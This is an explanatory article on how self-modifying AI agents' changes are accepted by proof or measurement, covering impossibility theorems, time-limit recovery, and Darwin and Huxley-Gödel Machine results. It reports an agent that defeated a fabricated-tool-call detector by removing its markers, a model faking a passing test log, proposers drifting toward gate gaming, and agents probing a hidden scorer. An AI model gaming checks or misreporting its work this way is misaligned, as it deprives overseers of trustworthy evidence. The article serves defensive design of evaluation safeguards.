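# Gates for Self-Modification: Accepting an AI Agent's Changes to Itself by Proof, Measurement or Both

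## What an acceptance gate for self-modification is

An acceptance gate for self-modification is the rule for deciding which of an AI agent's changes to itself take effect. An AI agent today is a program built around a language model. The model reads a task, picks an action such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result, and continues until it finishes. The agent's behavior depends on the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and on the harness (the prompts, tools, rules and code around the model). An agent that can edit files can often edit parts of its own harness, and a gate is needed because some of those edits help and others do harm.

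The problem is older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that stored its problem-solving heuristics as pieces of code and could generate, modify and test new ones. The survey, following a criticism that its co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1987, says the program's success depended heavily on its user, who acted as the gate by reading the output and pruning bad heuristics by hand. That works when one person can read the changes, but current agents can go through hundreds of proposals in a run, and an automatic rule usually accepts or rejects them.

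### The loop, with one edit followed through it

Suppose a coding agent repairs bugs. Its prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before every task, is about a page long. The current version of the agent is the incumbent. A proposer, which is whatever generates the changes, reviews the agent's recent failures and finds several where the agent reported a bug as fixed without rerunning the code. So the proposer writes one new instruction: "Before you report a fix, rerun the test that failed." The candidate is the incumbent with only that line added.

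The proposer is often the agent itself, though it can be a separate system. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, used a second language model to suggest one prompt edit per round. Each edit added an instruction or rewrote, deleted or merged existing ones.

Next the gate compares the candidate with the incumbent and accepts or rejects it. Suppose it runs both on the same 40 bugs, none of which the proposer used in writing the edit. The incumbent fixes 22 and the candidate fixes 24. The most common rule, called a greedy gate, accepts any candidate whose measured score is higher than the incumbent's, so the new line passes. The system then commits the candidate, which means that it becomes the incumbent and the next proposal starts from the longer prompt. If the candidate had fixed only 21, the system would have dropped the line and kept the old prompt. Either way,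 the proposer then makes another candidate.

Fixing two more bugs out of 40 is weak evidence that the candidate is better. Suppose it fixed five bugs that the incumbent missed, missed three that the incumbent fixed, and matched it on the other 32. An agent's results vary from run to run, so the two versions could disagree on eight bugs even if the added line had no effect. Each disagreement would then be equally likely to favor either version, and the candidate would come out ahead on five or more of the eight about 36% of the time. The gate may well have accepted a line that does nothing.

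A false commit is the acceptance of a candidate that only ties with the incumbent, or does worse, on the true objective. ZayxShawn uses a separate term, harmful commit, for a change that makes the agent strictly worse. The true objective here is how well the agent repairs the bugs its users will bring to it. Nobody can measure that in full, so the 40 bugs are used as a proxy.

### What agents modify today

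Ren and colleagues divide the field by what the update changes. Some systems update the model's weights, which is slower but spreads any gain across many kinds of task. Others update the harness ("scaffold" in the survey), which is typically faster and easier to reverse. A person can delete a bad instruction in a second, but undoing a weight update means restoring a saved copy of the model. Someone must also first discover that the update was bad, which they can't do by reading billions of changed weights.

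Harness changes are more common in work on self-modifying agents. The first five systems that ZayxShawn lists under that heading all make them. For example, Voyager builds up a library of skills, and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code.

Laboratories run a much slower version of the loop, in which the candidate is the next model and people decide whether to use it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines "led" as meaning that a person describes the task in broad terms and oversees the work, while the AI does most of it. Anthropic found no area in which Claude was fully autonomous.

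This figure is self-reported. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that Claude agents picked about 15,000 work items out of internal messages and documents and then rated them. That article appeared on 31 October and gave no figure for a later month. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it concerns speed, so it doesn't update the 26%. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

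### Sound gates and complete gates

A gate can wrongly accept a change or wrongly refuse one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in notation. The incumbent p and the candidate q are both programs, and J is the true score, which may be uncomputable. The gate is a function V that always halts and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject".

- The gate is sound if V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p), for every p and q. A sound gate never makes a false commit.
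- The gate is complete if J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1, for every p and q. A complete gate never rejects a real improvement.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects every candidate is sound because it never accepts a bad change, but it also stops the agent from ever changing. A gate that accepts every candidate is complete, but it lets in every harmful edit. A claim that a gate made "no false commits" is therefore not very informative without the number of real improvements the gate accepted.

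Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can have both properties for all possible programs. In less extreme settings, strengthening one can still weaken the other, as the bug-fixing agent shows. Suppose its designers guard against luck by requiring a candidate to win at least seven of the eight bugs on which the two versions differ. The chance of accepting a useless line falls from 36% under the greedy gate to less than 4%. But a line that really helps, winning each disputed bug with probability five in eight, now passes about 14% of the time, down from about 65%. More test bugs would reduce this tradeoff, but each decision would take more computation.

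### Three kinds of evidence

A gate can require a candidate to come with a formal proof that it satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of the desired property. A fixed program checks the proof step by step, so acceptance doesn't depend on luck in a test. The best-known such design is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It rewrites its own code only after it finds a proof that the rewrite raises expected utility. The approach is limited by which useful properties anyone can prove. Nobody knows how to prove that an English sentence about rerunning tests will make a language model fix more bugs. It is far more realistic to prove that a change to the agent's file-handling code never lets the agent write outside the project folder.

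Measurement requires less than proof because the gate doesn't need a theory of why the edit works. The gate runs the candidate, or has something else judge it, and compares scores. The judge may be a test suite, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) or another language model acting as a reviewer. This method applies to anything that runs, including instructions in English, and current self-modifying agents usually use it. The evidence covers only the tasks in the test, under the test's conditions, and includes any noise in the runs.

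A hybrid gate requires more than one kind of evidence. For the coding agent, it might check a proof that the edited agent still obeys the file-access rule, then measure the repair rate on the 40 bugs, and send the change to a person for review if it affects anything sensitive. Each check covers properties that the others can't, but the gate still misses any property that nobody specified, measured or thought to look at.

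### Selecting and training

A gate resembles the signal that trains a model, since both score behaviour and favour whatever scores well, but they use the score at different stages. During training, an algorithm repeatedly scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to raise the score, so the score shapes the result in fine detail. A gate scores a finished candidate and only accepts or rejects it. In the example, the new instruction came from the agent's failure logs and not from the 40 test bugs, so the result on those bugs has some value as evidence.

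This advantage shrinks with repetition. After one commit, the prompt contains one line selected for its results on the 40 bugs. After two hundred rounds against the same bugs, most of the prompt may consist of such lines. If useless edits pass 36% of the time, many will enter the prompt only because they did well on these particular bugs. The prompt then begins to fit the test, even without gradient updates.

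A proposer fits its changes to the gate faster when it learns the verdicts. Designers have a good reason to share them, because a proposer with a record of past rejections can avoid repeating them. But the same record also gives the proposer information about the gate. Moser and colleagues point out that accept and reject outcomes, query access and leaked transcripts each let a proposer build a predictive model of the gate, even when its code stays hidden. If someone fine-tunes the proposer on the changes that passed, the gate literally becomes a training signal, though a coarse one.

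So a gate's accuracy on its first fifty candidates is weak evidence of its accuracy on the five-hundredth. By then the process that produces candidates may have adapted to the test, and some candidates will pass without the improvement the gate was meant to detect. This is usually called gaming, but it can happen without any intent, as it did with the seven lucky lines in the prompt.

### Why errors cost more here than in software testing

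Ordinary software teams also accept bad changes. A bug gets past the tests, users complain, and a developer reverts the commit. This works because the bug doesn't influence the developer who writes the next patch or, usually, the test suite.

A self-modifying agent lacks that separation, because each accepted change alters the agent that proposes the next one. Suppose the gate accepts the instruction "Prefer the smallest edit that makes the failing test pass" because it raised the score on the 40 bugs. The agent may then follow that instruction when it edits its own harness, and propose narrow patches aimed at whatever test it last failed. Later candidates also only have to beat an incumbent that already contains the mistake, so a version that is merely less bad can count as progress.

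Even without that feedback, errors accumulate. ZayxShawn ran prompt-editing agents in a setting where no real gain was available, so the right number of commits was about zero. A greedy gate made 13 to 21 commits per run, of which 72% to 100% were false on a separate set of problems, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy. These were small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) answering short maths and science questions, and the size of the loss may not carry over to larger agents. The proposer was a separate model that the edits could not change, so the experiment also leaves out the damage that a worsened proposer could add. Moser and colleagues construct a theoretical chain of updates in which every step raises the score on a timed benchmark but lowers the true score, with no adversary involved.

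Generations of models at a laboratory depend on one another in a similar way. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The commentary is sceptical of the rule, partly because safety work is exempt and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

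The worst case is a change to the gate itself. If the bug-fixing agent can write to the folder that holds the 40 test bugs, an accepted instruction to "delete tests that are out of date" could weaken every later decision while the scores went up. Designers therefore try to keep the evaluator, the test data, the acceptance rule and the records in a protected layer that no candidate can alter. The records are needed to undo a bad commit. The success-story algorithm, developed by Schmidhuber and colleagues in the 1990s, backtracks through a system's past self-modifications and removes those that long-term reward does not support. An agent that could rewrite its own reward history would defeat that check too.

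## What no automatic gate can guarantee

A larger test set reduces both kinds of error, but no amount of testing or code analysis can eliminate them for a gate that has to work on every possible program. Moser and colleagues prove this by describing, for any such gate, a candidate that it must get wrong.

### A candidate that runs the gate on itself

In the proof, a program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. It scores 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. The incumbent p stops and outputs 0, so it scores 0. A candidate therefore improves on p exactly when the candidate outputs 1.

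Suppose someone has a gate V that is both sound and complete. V is a program, so another program can contain a copy of it. The candidate q contains such a copy and, on the input 0, does the following:

1. It runs V on the pair (p, q), which is the very comparison the real gate has to make.
2. If V accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If V rejects, q outputs 1.

Suppose the gate accepts q. The copy of the gate inside q is the same program running on the same input, so it accepts too. Then q outputs 0, scores 0 and only ties with the incumbent. The gate has therefore made a false commit, which a sound gate never does.

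If the gate instead rejects q, the copy also rejects it, so q outputs 1 and scores 1 against the incumbent's 0. The gate has then rejected a real improvement, which a complete gate never does.

V has to return one of these verdicts, and each is wrong, so no gate is both sound and complete. Even a perfect analysis of q's code would show only that q does the opposite of V's verdict, which leaves V with no correct verdict to return. A designer can't fix this by making V treat q as a special case, because the patched gate is a new program, and another candidate can be built to do the opposite of its verdict.

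The program q can run V on its own code, although it seems to need that code before anyone has finished writing it. Some programs even print their own complete text. Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 gives the general result that, for any mechanical procedure f that turns one program into another, some program n behaves exactly as f(n) does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* derives self-reproducing programs from the theorem in one line. Here, f takes a program e and writes a new program that runs V on (p, e) and outputs the opposite of the verdict. The theorem supplies a q that behaves like f(q), which is the candidate above.

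*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same device against a verifier that judges whether an AI model's outputs are always acceptable. The model runs the verifier on its own code. If the verifier clears that code, the model misbehaves on at least one input.

### What the proof assumes

The gate must always halt. If V ran forever on q, then q would also run forever and score 0. V would have made no mistake, but it would also have given no verdict, leaving the agent waiting.

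The score must not limit the candidate's running time, because q has to run an entire gate before it outputs anything. The programs considered must also include some that can contain the gate. An agent that can execute arbitrary code meets this second condition in principle.

The choice of score matters much less. Moser and colleagues show that the argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Average reward in a simulated environment and success rate on a benchmark both qualify.

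Most of this follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. It says that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of behavior, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once the incumbent is fixed, "scores higher than the incumbent" is a property that some programs have and others lack, so no gate can decide it for every candidate. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about judging single candidates is close to a restatement of Rice's, and they claim no new mathematical technique. They add the explicit candidate, an extension to searching, and an account of when the guarantees come back. They also supply versions of the three main theorems in Lean, a system that checks proofs mechanically. There is little reason to doubt the mathematics, but it is less clear how much it matters for gates that people actually build.

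### Searching, randomizing and hiding

A self-modifying agent may not need to classify every candidate correctly, only to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains any. Moser and colleagues prove that no procedure can always do this either, even if it can read the code that generates the list.

Their generator produces a list with a candidate q first, followed by copies of the incumbent. The program q runs the search procedure on this list and outputs 0 if the procedure picks q, or 1 otherwise. If the procedure picks q, then q is no better than the incumbent. Otherwise, q is an improvement, but the procedure has returned either nothing or a copy of the incumbent.

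Randomness can keep q from predicting a particular verdict, but it doesn't let a gate judge anything that a deterministic gate couldn't. Suppose a gate that flips coins halts on every sequence of flips and errs on any pair with probability at most one third. An ordinary program can then simulate all the sequences, add up the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when it is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete deterministic gate, which cannot exist, so the randomized gate can't exist either.

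Hiding the gate's code protects against a proposer that submits one patch and learns nothing in return. The proof builds q out of V, so a proposer that has never seen V can't build q that way. But q still exists as a possible program, so the gate still isn't right about every program. The protection also wears off as a proposer sees verdicts and learns to predict them. It would last if the proposer never learned anything about the gate, though Moser and colleagues consider that a strong restriction, typical of very conservative systems.

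Giving the gate a memory doesn't help either, since for each state the memory can be in, some candidate defeats the gate in that state. Dividing the work among a proposer, a reviewer and a coordinator doesn't help, because a single program can simulate all three. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, since a candidate can't contain a copy of that person, but the person may still judge badly.

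### Why a gate that accepts only proofs misses infinitely many improvements

A designer can keep a gate sound by giving up completeness. The Gödel machine does this by accepting only proven improvements. If the proof system proves only true statements, such a gate never makes a false commit, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements.

A program could list every pair (p, q) that the gate would ever accept. It would go through all possible texts in order of length, check each one as a proof, and write down the pair whenever the check succeeded.

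No program can list all the true improvements and nothing else. With the simple score from before, q improves on p when q outputs 1 and p does not. Running q will eventually confirm that it outputs 1, but p may fail to output 1 by running forever, and waiting never confirms that. If such a list existed, a program could use it to decide whether any program p ever outputs 1. It would take a q known to output 1, run p while reading the list, and stop when p outputs 1 or the pair (p, q) appears. One of the two must happen eventually, so this would solve a version of the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1937 that no program can solve that problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of this argument, which Emil Post published in 1944.

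So the gate's list differs from the set of true improvements, and because the gate is sound, it differs only by leaving some out. There must be infinitely many improvements that the gate never accepts. If there were only finitely many, someone could add them by hand and obtain a complete list, which can't exist.

With this score, the unavoidable misses occur where the incumbent fails by running forever. If the incumbent has visibly output 0, a record of q's run is enough to prove the improvement. Such a record is not enough for more demanding scores. If a program scores 1 only when it finishes on every possible input, infinitely many improvements cannot be proved, even for one fixed incumbent. The theorem doesn't establish how many of the missed programs anyone would want.

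### What a time limit restores

In practice, every test suite has a timeout, and a time limit can turn an undecidable question into a decidable one. *Rice's Theorem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, gives the simplest case: anyone can find out whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this question because the theorem concerns what a program computes, not how long it takes.

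Moser and colleagues therefore limit the number of steps T for running each program, the number of proposals, and the number of steps for generating each proposal. The gate runs the incumbent and then each proposal in turn for up to T steps, and returns the first proposal that scores higher than the incumbent. This procedure always finishes. It returns a candidate only if that candidate beats the incumbent on the timed score, and it always finds one if any of the proposals does, provided that every proposal is generated within its time limit. The limits can vary, as long as the gate can compute them in advance.

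With a time limit, the candidate that runs the gate on itself times out. Suppose the gate allows ten minutes per program. To judge a candidate, the gate runs it for up to ten minutes, so a candidate that first runs a copy of the gate on itself can't finish in time. Its timed score is 0, and the gate is correct to reject it by that score. But if the candidate were allowed to keep running, the copy would reject it and it would then output 1. The gate has therefore still rejected an improvement, as measured by the score without a time limit.

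Even the guarantee about the timed score is harder to establish for language-model agents. They interact with an environment and their results vary, so the relevant score is an average. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can compute this average exactly if there are finitely many actions and observations, the number of steps is fixed, the agent's computation per step is capped, and the gate can compute every probability and reward as an exact fraction. Nobody can describe the bugs that users will report next month this precisely. A gate that can only approximate the scores can still accept a candidate once the approximation guarantees that the candidate leads by some minimum amount, but it will miss smaller gains.

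The computation needed for exhaustive checking also grows very quickly with input length. Melo and colleagues note that a system which always halts and takes inputs of L bits can in principle be checked by trying all 2^L inputs. A 100-bit input is about a dozen characters of text, and there are more than 10^30 possible inputs of that length.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that being finite isn't enough to make a system's safety checkable if the system keeps changing. A checker can decide whether one particular finite system is safe, but no algorithm can certify a safety property across finite systems of every size, and self-modification may lead to a system that nobody has checked. This is a single-author preprint, and its broader claims about general intelligence need more support than these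 theorems give. The objection is compatible with the recovery result, which covers only one decision at a time, under limits the gate has fixed.

### How the measured score can rise while the true score falls

A gate that is perfect by the timed score can still accept changes that make an agent worse at every step. The chain of updates by Moser and colleagues mentioned earlier is an example, and it needs no self-reference. With ten tasks and a time limit, the measured score counts the tasks that a program gets right within the limit, and the true score counts all the tasks it gets right, however long it takes.

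The starting version solves all ten tasks but takes slightly too long on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update then makes one of the slow solutions fast enough and another one wrong.

| Accepted updates | Right within the limit (measured score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
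| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and each decision is correct by its own score. It scores a slow success the same as a wrong answer, so the loss never appears in the comparison. Something similar could happen to a coding agent if an edit told it to settle for the first plausible fix. The agent would now finish within the limit on easy bugs that it used to check at length, but it would get hard bugs wrong when they needed that checking.

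Whether this counts as harm depends on the users. If nobody will wait longer than the time limit, slow answers are worthless and the measured score is the better guide. The construction also deliberately places every delay just beyond the limit, so it shows that such drift is possible but not how common it is.

A longer time limit exposes the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend re-evaluating from time to time with a larger budget. After the fifth update, the current version scores 5 without the tight limit and the previous version scores 6, a difference that could pass for noise in a real agent. The loss is much clearer against the original version, which scores 10, so the system needs to keep its old versions to test against them. It is an open question how fast the drift can grow when the proposer adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

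### Worst cases and typical proposals

One objection is that nobody submits candidates like q. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, makes a similar objection to a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI. The response points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have formally verified an operating system, and writing a program whose result is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

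This is right about frequency. The theorems show that every gate fails on at least one candidate, but they give no error rate. "Not sound and complete" describes a gate that is wrong about one proposal in a billion as well as one that is wrong about half of them. Half of the construction is also of no practical use to a proposer. Moser and colleagues present q as the formal counterpart of gaming an evaluator, but a proposer that wants its change accepted gains nothing from a candidate that performs well only after rejection.

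The objection is weaker where the proposer adapts to the gate. CSER's reassurance depends on a program's author wanting it to be predictable, but a process that keeps whatever passes the gate doesn't select for predictability. Its proposals can drift towards changes the gate wrongly accepts, even if no one intends it. How often that happens can't be derived from the theorems and has to be measured by experiment. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

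Designers can also make use of the distinction between arbitrary and particular programs. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from a finite set of operations that provably have the desired property and building systems only from those. For a gate, this means restricting what the proposer may write. If candidates may change only a few numerical settings within fixed ranges, the gate never has to evaluate a program that contains the gate.

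### Choosing which error to tolerate

No general-purpose gate can rule out both accepting bad changes and rejecting good ones, so its designers have to choose which error to risk, and the choice can depend on the kind of change. For the bug-fixing agent, a bad change to the code that controls file access could destroy data before anyone noticed, so it makes sense to reject any such change that lacks a proof, even though some good changes will be lost. A new line in the prompt is easy to delete, so a gate can let through an occasional useless one, as long as a record of the change survives.

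No one can show that, for arbitrary programs, a gate accepts only improvements, so any guarantee should state its limits. A supportable claim would be that the gate examined at most 50 candidates per round, gave each ten minutes per bug on a stated set of 40 bugs, and accepted only those that fixed more bugs than the current agent in those runs. Readers can then see what the gate did not test, such as fixes that take more than ten minutes, other bugs and variation between runs. Periodic re-evaluations should use longer time limits, different bugs and repeated runs, and should also compare the agent with its older versions.

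## Defining improvement and keeping the test out of the agent's reach

Before building a gate, its designers have to decide what counts as an improvement and which parts of the system a candidate may change. A gate could compare two versions on 40 bugs without error and still be misleading if it measures the wrong thing or relies on logs that the candidate wrote itself.

### One version or a way of making versions

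Suppose an automated training loop trains a copy of the current model with a lower learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights) and gets a more accurate model. The loop could adopt the trained model with its weights frozen. It could also adopt the lower learning rate for all future training. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which proposes gates based on statistical tests, points out that these decisions need different evidence.

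One observation for the frozen model is the pair of scores the candidate and the incumbent get on a newly drawn task. One observation for the learning rate requires a new pair of training runs, one under each rule, with the same data and scoring. Training involves chance, so one good model may just be a lucky run, and testing it on a thousand questions still gives only one observation about the learning rate.

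The bug-fixing agent has the same problem. Testing the line "Before you report a fix, rerun the test that failed" can justify keeping it, but can't show that reviewing failures and adding an instruction is a good way to produce future edits. To learn that, someone would have to run the whole procedure many times and compare the resulting agents.

The designers also have to specify the tasks and the score. Wu and colleagues define the true value of a version s as U(s) = E[r(s, Z)], where r is a score between 0 and 1 and Z is a task drawn from a stated distribution P. A candidate c improves on s if U(c) > U(s). If the gate draws its tasks at random from a fixed pool of 40 bugs, P covers only those bugs, not the ones that users will report.

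Small adjustments to the score can reverse a verdict. Suppose a candidate beats the incumbent by 0.1 on nine tasks and loses by 1.0 on the tenth, for an average difference of −0.01. If the designers cap the size of each difference at 0.2 so that no single task dominates, the average becomes +0.07 and the worse candidate passes. Capping may be sensible, but passing the gate then shows a gain only in the capped score.

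The objective also has to stay the same from one decision to the next. Otherwise, the gate could accept a change that makes the agent more accurate but slower, then accept one that makes it faster but less accurate, and the agent could end up where it started.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests on coding benchmarks, on the grounds that nobody can prove in practice that most changes help. Their system (DGM) starts from one simple coding agent, built around a frozen language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each iteration goes as follows:

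1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks. It archives the child if the child's code compiles and the child can still edit a codebase, and otherwise discards it.

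The archive rule is much looser than a greedy gate, which requires every child to beat its parent. A child that scores below its parent still enters the archive, and its score only affects how often it becomes a parent and whether it is the best agent at the end. In the main run, two agents in the best agent's line of descent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A greedy gate would have cut off that line.

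The researchers also tried the system without an archive, always modifying the latest version that could still edit code, and it did worse. That comparison supports keeping old versions to branch from, but it doesn't show how a gate that accepts only children that score higher than their parents would have done, because the system without an archive also accepted children that scored lower.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the first agent. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software repair tasks that people have confirmed are solvable. The changes included an editing tool that replaces one exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and a workflow that makes several attempts and has a model choose one.

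Some of this gain probably comes from selection. Full evaluations were too expensive, so the researchers tested each child agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it could edit code, and tested only the leading agents on 200. The reported scores come from those same tasks. On Polyglot, a second benchmark that covers several programming languages, the researchers later ran the full set. The score had risen from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller.

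Most of it remained, though, and other checks also suggest real improvement. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, the first agent's harness scored 19.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the evolved harness scored 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen, about twice the starting score. An agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 24.5% against the original agent's 20.0%.

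### Better now or better at improving further

The DGM uses its benchmark score both as a measure of how well an agent repairs software and as a proxy for how well it will modify itself, since self-modification is also a coding task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a successor to the DGM, notes that this reasoning fails outside coding. An agent that learns to write better poems doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code.

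Even within coding, an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that high-scoring agents can have unproductive descendants while lower-scoring agents start lines that improve further. They call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch. To measure it, they define an agent's clade as the agent and all its descendants, and its clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected score of the agent that the search would finally select from that clade.

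On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the score-based measures that guided the DGM and another self-improving coding agent, SICA, had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with this long-run potential. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure, which is the share of successes among all test results in a clade, reached 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other. Suppose agent A fixes 12 of 20 bugs and its two children fix 8 and 7, while agent B fixes 10 and its children fix 13 and 14. A has the better score, but its clade's success rate is 45% and B's is 62%, so the system is more likely to choose B as the next parent.

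The higher correlations are partly expected, since the estimate uses descendants' results to predict how good the descendants can get. But the measure also helped the Huxley-Gödel Machine find an agent that scored 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified, above the earlier methods, with 2.38 times less processor time.

CMP is harder to use in a gate than in a search. A new candidate has no descendants, so its CMP has to be estimated from its own test results, which is the measure the designers wanted to replace. Getting more evidence means letting the candidate modify itself before the gate decides, probably several times, because each line of descent depends on chance. Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of CMP would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. Their proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests can be repeated under the same conditions,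 that each modification uses one unit of the budget, and that searching for proofs uses none of it. In the original Gödel machine, proof searches used up computing time and trials could not be repeated.

The right choice depends on what the agent is for. If a company wants a better bug-fixer next week, the gate should certify present performance. In a long search, where nobody uses the intermediate agents, rejecting every change that temporarily lowers performance can be a mistake. CMP, as used here, still measures potential to score well on a coding benchmark, so it misses whatever that benchmark leaves out.

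### Two answers to a test for invented tool use

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used the DGM on a fault in its own language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one case it produced a complete log of six passing tests that had never run. The false log then became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its code as tested, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system.

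The researchers built a detector for imitated tool calls. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its code added special markers to the log, so markers in the model's own text meant that the model had imitated a call. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding imitations and, if it had none, up to 1 more for using tools in all its model calls. Its final score was the average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2. The researchers hid the checking functions and told the agents not to change the markers.

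Over 150 iterations the system found two promising agents. One, node 96 in the archive, scored 1.67, a real but partial improvement. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, then tried remedies such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output when no tool had run.

Node 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, but it hadn't solved the problem. Its last change replaced the markers with a structured format for recording tool calls. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector couldn't find them without imitated markers. A comment in the code describes the edit as a change of format, so a hurried reviewer might have taken it for tidying up. The edit alone doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the detector, but a gate based only on scores would have ranked node 114 above node 96 either way. The researchers caught the problem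 because the archive let them trace every change.

Hiding the checking functions seems to have reduced this kind of gaming. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that it was more frequent when the functions were visible, although they give no rates. But node 114 arose even though the functions were hidden, because the agent could still edit the code that produced the evidence. Hiding a scorer can also give agents a reason to investigate it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by finding out how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing answer keys.

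### What belongs in the protected layer

Wu and colleagues draw much the same protected layer as the one outlined earlier, but node 114 shows that the evidence itself needs protection too. For an agent that edits its own harness, a reasonable list is:

- The evaluator. This includes the program that runs the tasks, the scoring code, the time limits, and any judge model together with its prompt.
- The test tasks and their answers. Candidates must be unable to read these as well as unable to change them, since an agent that has seen the answers can copy them into its own instructions.
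- The raw evidence that the evaluator uses. In the tool-use experiment, a program outside the agent could have run every tool call and kept its own log. Removing markers from the agent's code would then have left the true record intact.
- The acceptance rule and its running count of tests. A gate that limits its total risk of false commits has to count every attempt, including those that failed or crashed. If a restart reset the count, an agent could get a free retry by crashing after a bad result.
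- The records of versions, scores and verdicts, which people also need to trace a suspicious gain.
- The match between what the gate tested and what the system installs. A cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of the code, can show that nobody changed the candidate after its test.
- The agent's permissions. An edit that raises the repair rate gives no reason to let the agent reach new files or spend more money.

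Permissions need particular care when a system keeps several versions alive, as an archive does. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend up to 100 units and produces two acceptable successors. If each inherits the full allowance, together they can spend 200 without either breaking its own limit. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the allowance in an outside ledger, which divides it between the successors and doesn't refund past spending when an old version is restored.

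The protected layer need not include the proposer. In the *Hyperagents* system, the agent can rewrite the procedure that generates its future changes, but the evaluation stays fixed, and in the main experiments so does the method for choosing parents. A bad edit to the proposer may waste many iterations, but the candidates it produces are still evaluated by the same test.

The drawback of protection is that the agent can't improve the protected parts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a fully self-referential system would also be able to modify its evaluation. One practical reason the DGM's designers give for keeping archive maintenance and parent selection fixed is that letting them evolve too could have required exponentially more computation.

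### Why a new evaluator needs separate permission

Evaluators do need changes, because tests contain mistakes, users' needs shift, and an agent may outgrow its benchmark. Suppose the bug-fixing agent proposes to drop six of the 40 bugs because their tests are faulty. It could be right, but the gate only checks whether a candidate fixes more bugs than the incumbent, and that comparison can't show, on either set of bugs, whether the six tests are faulty.

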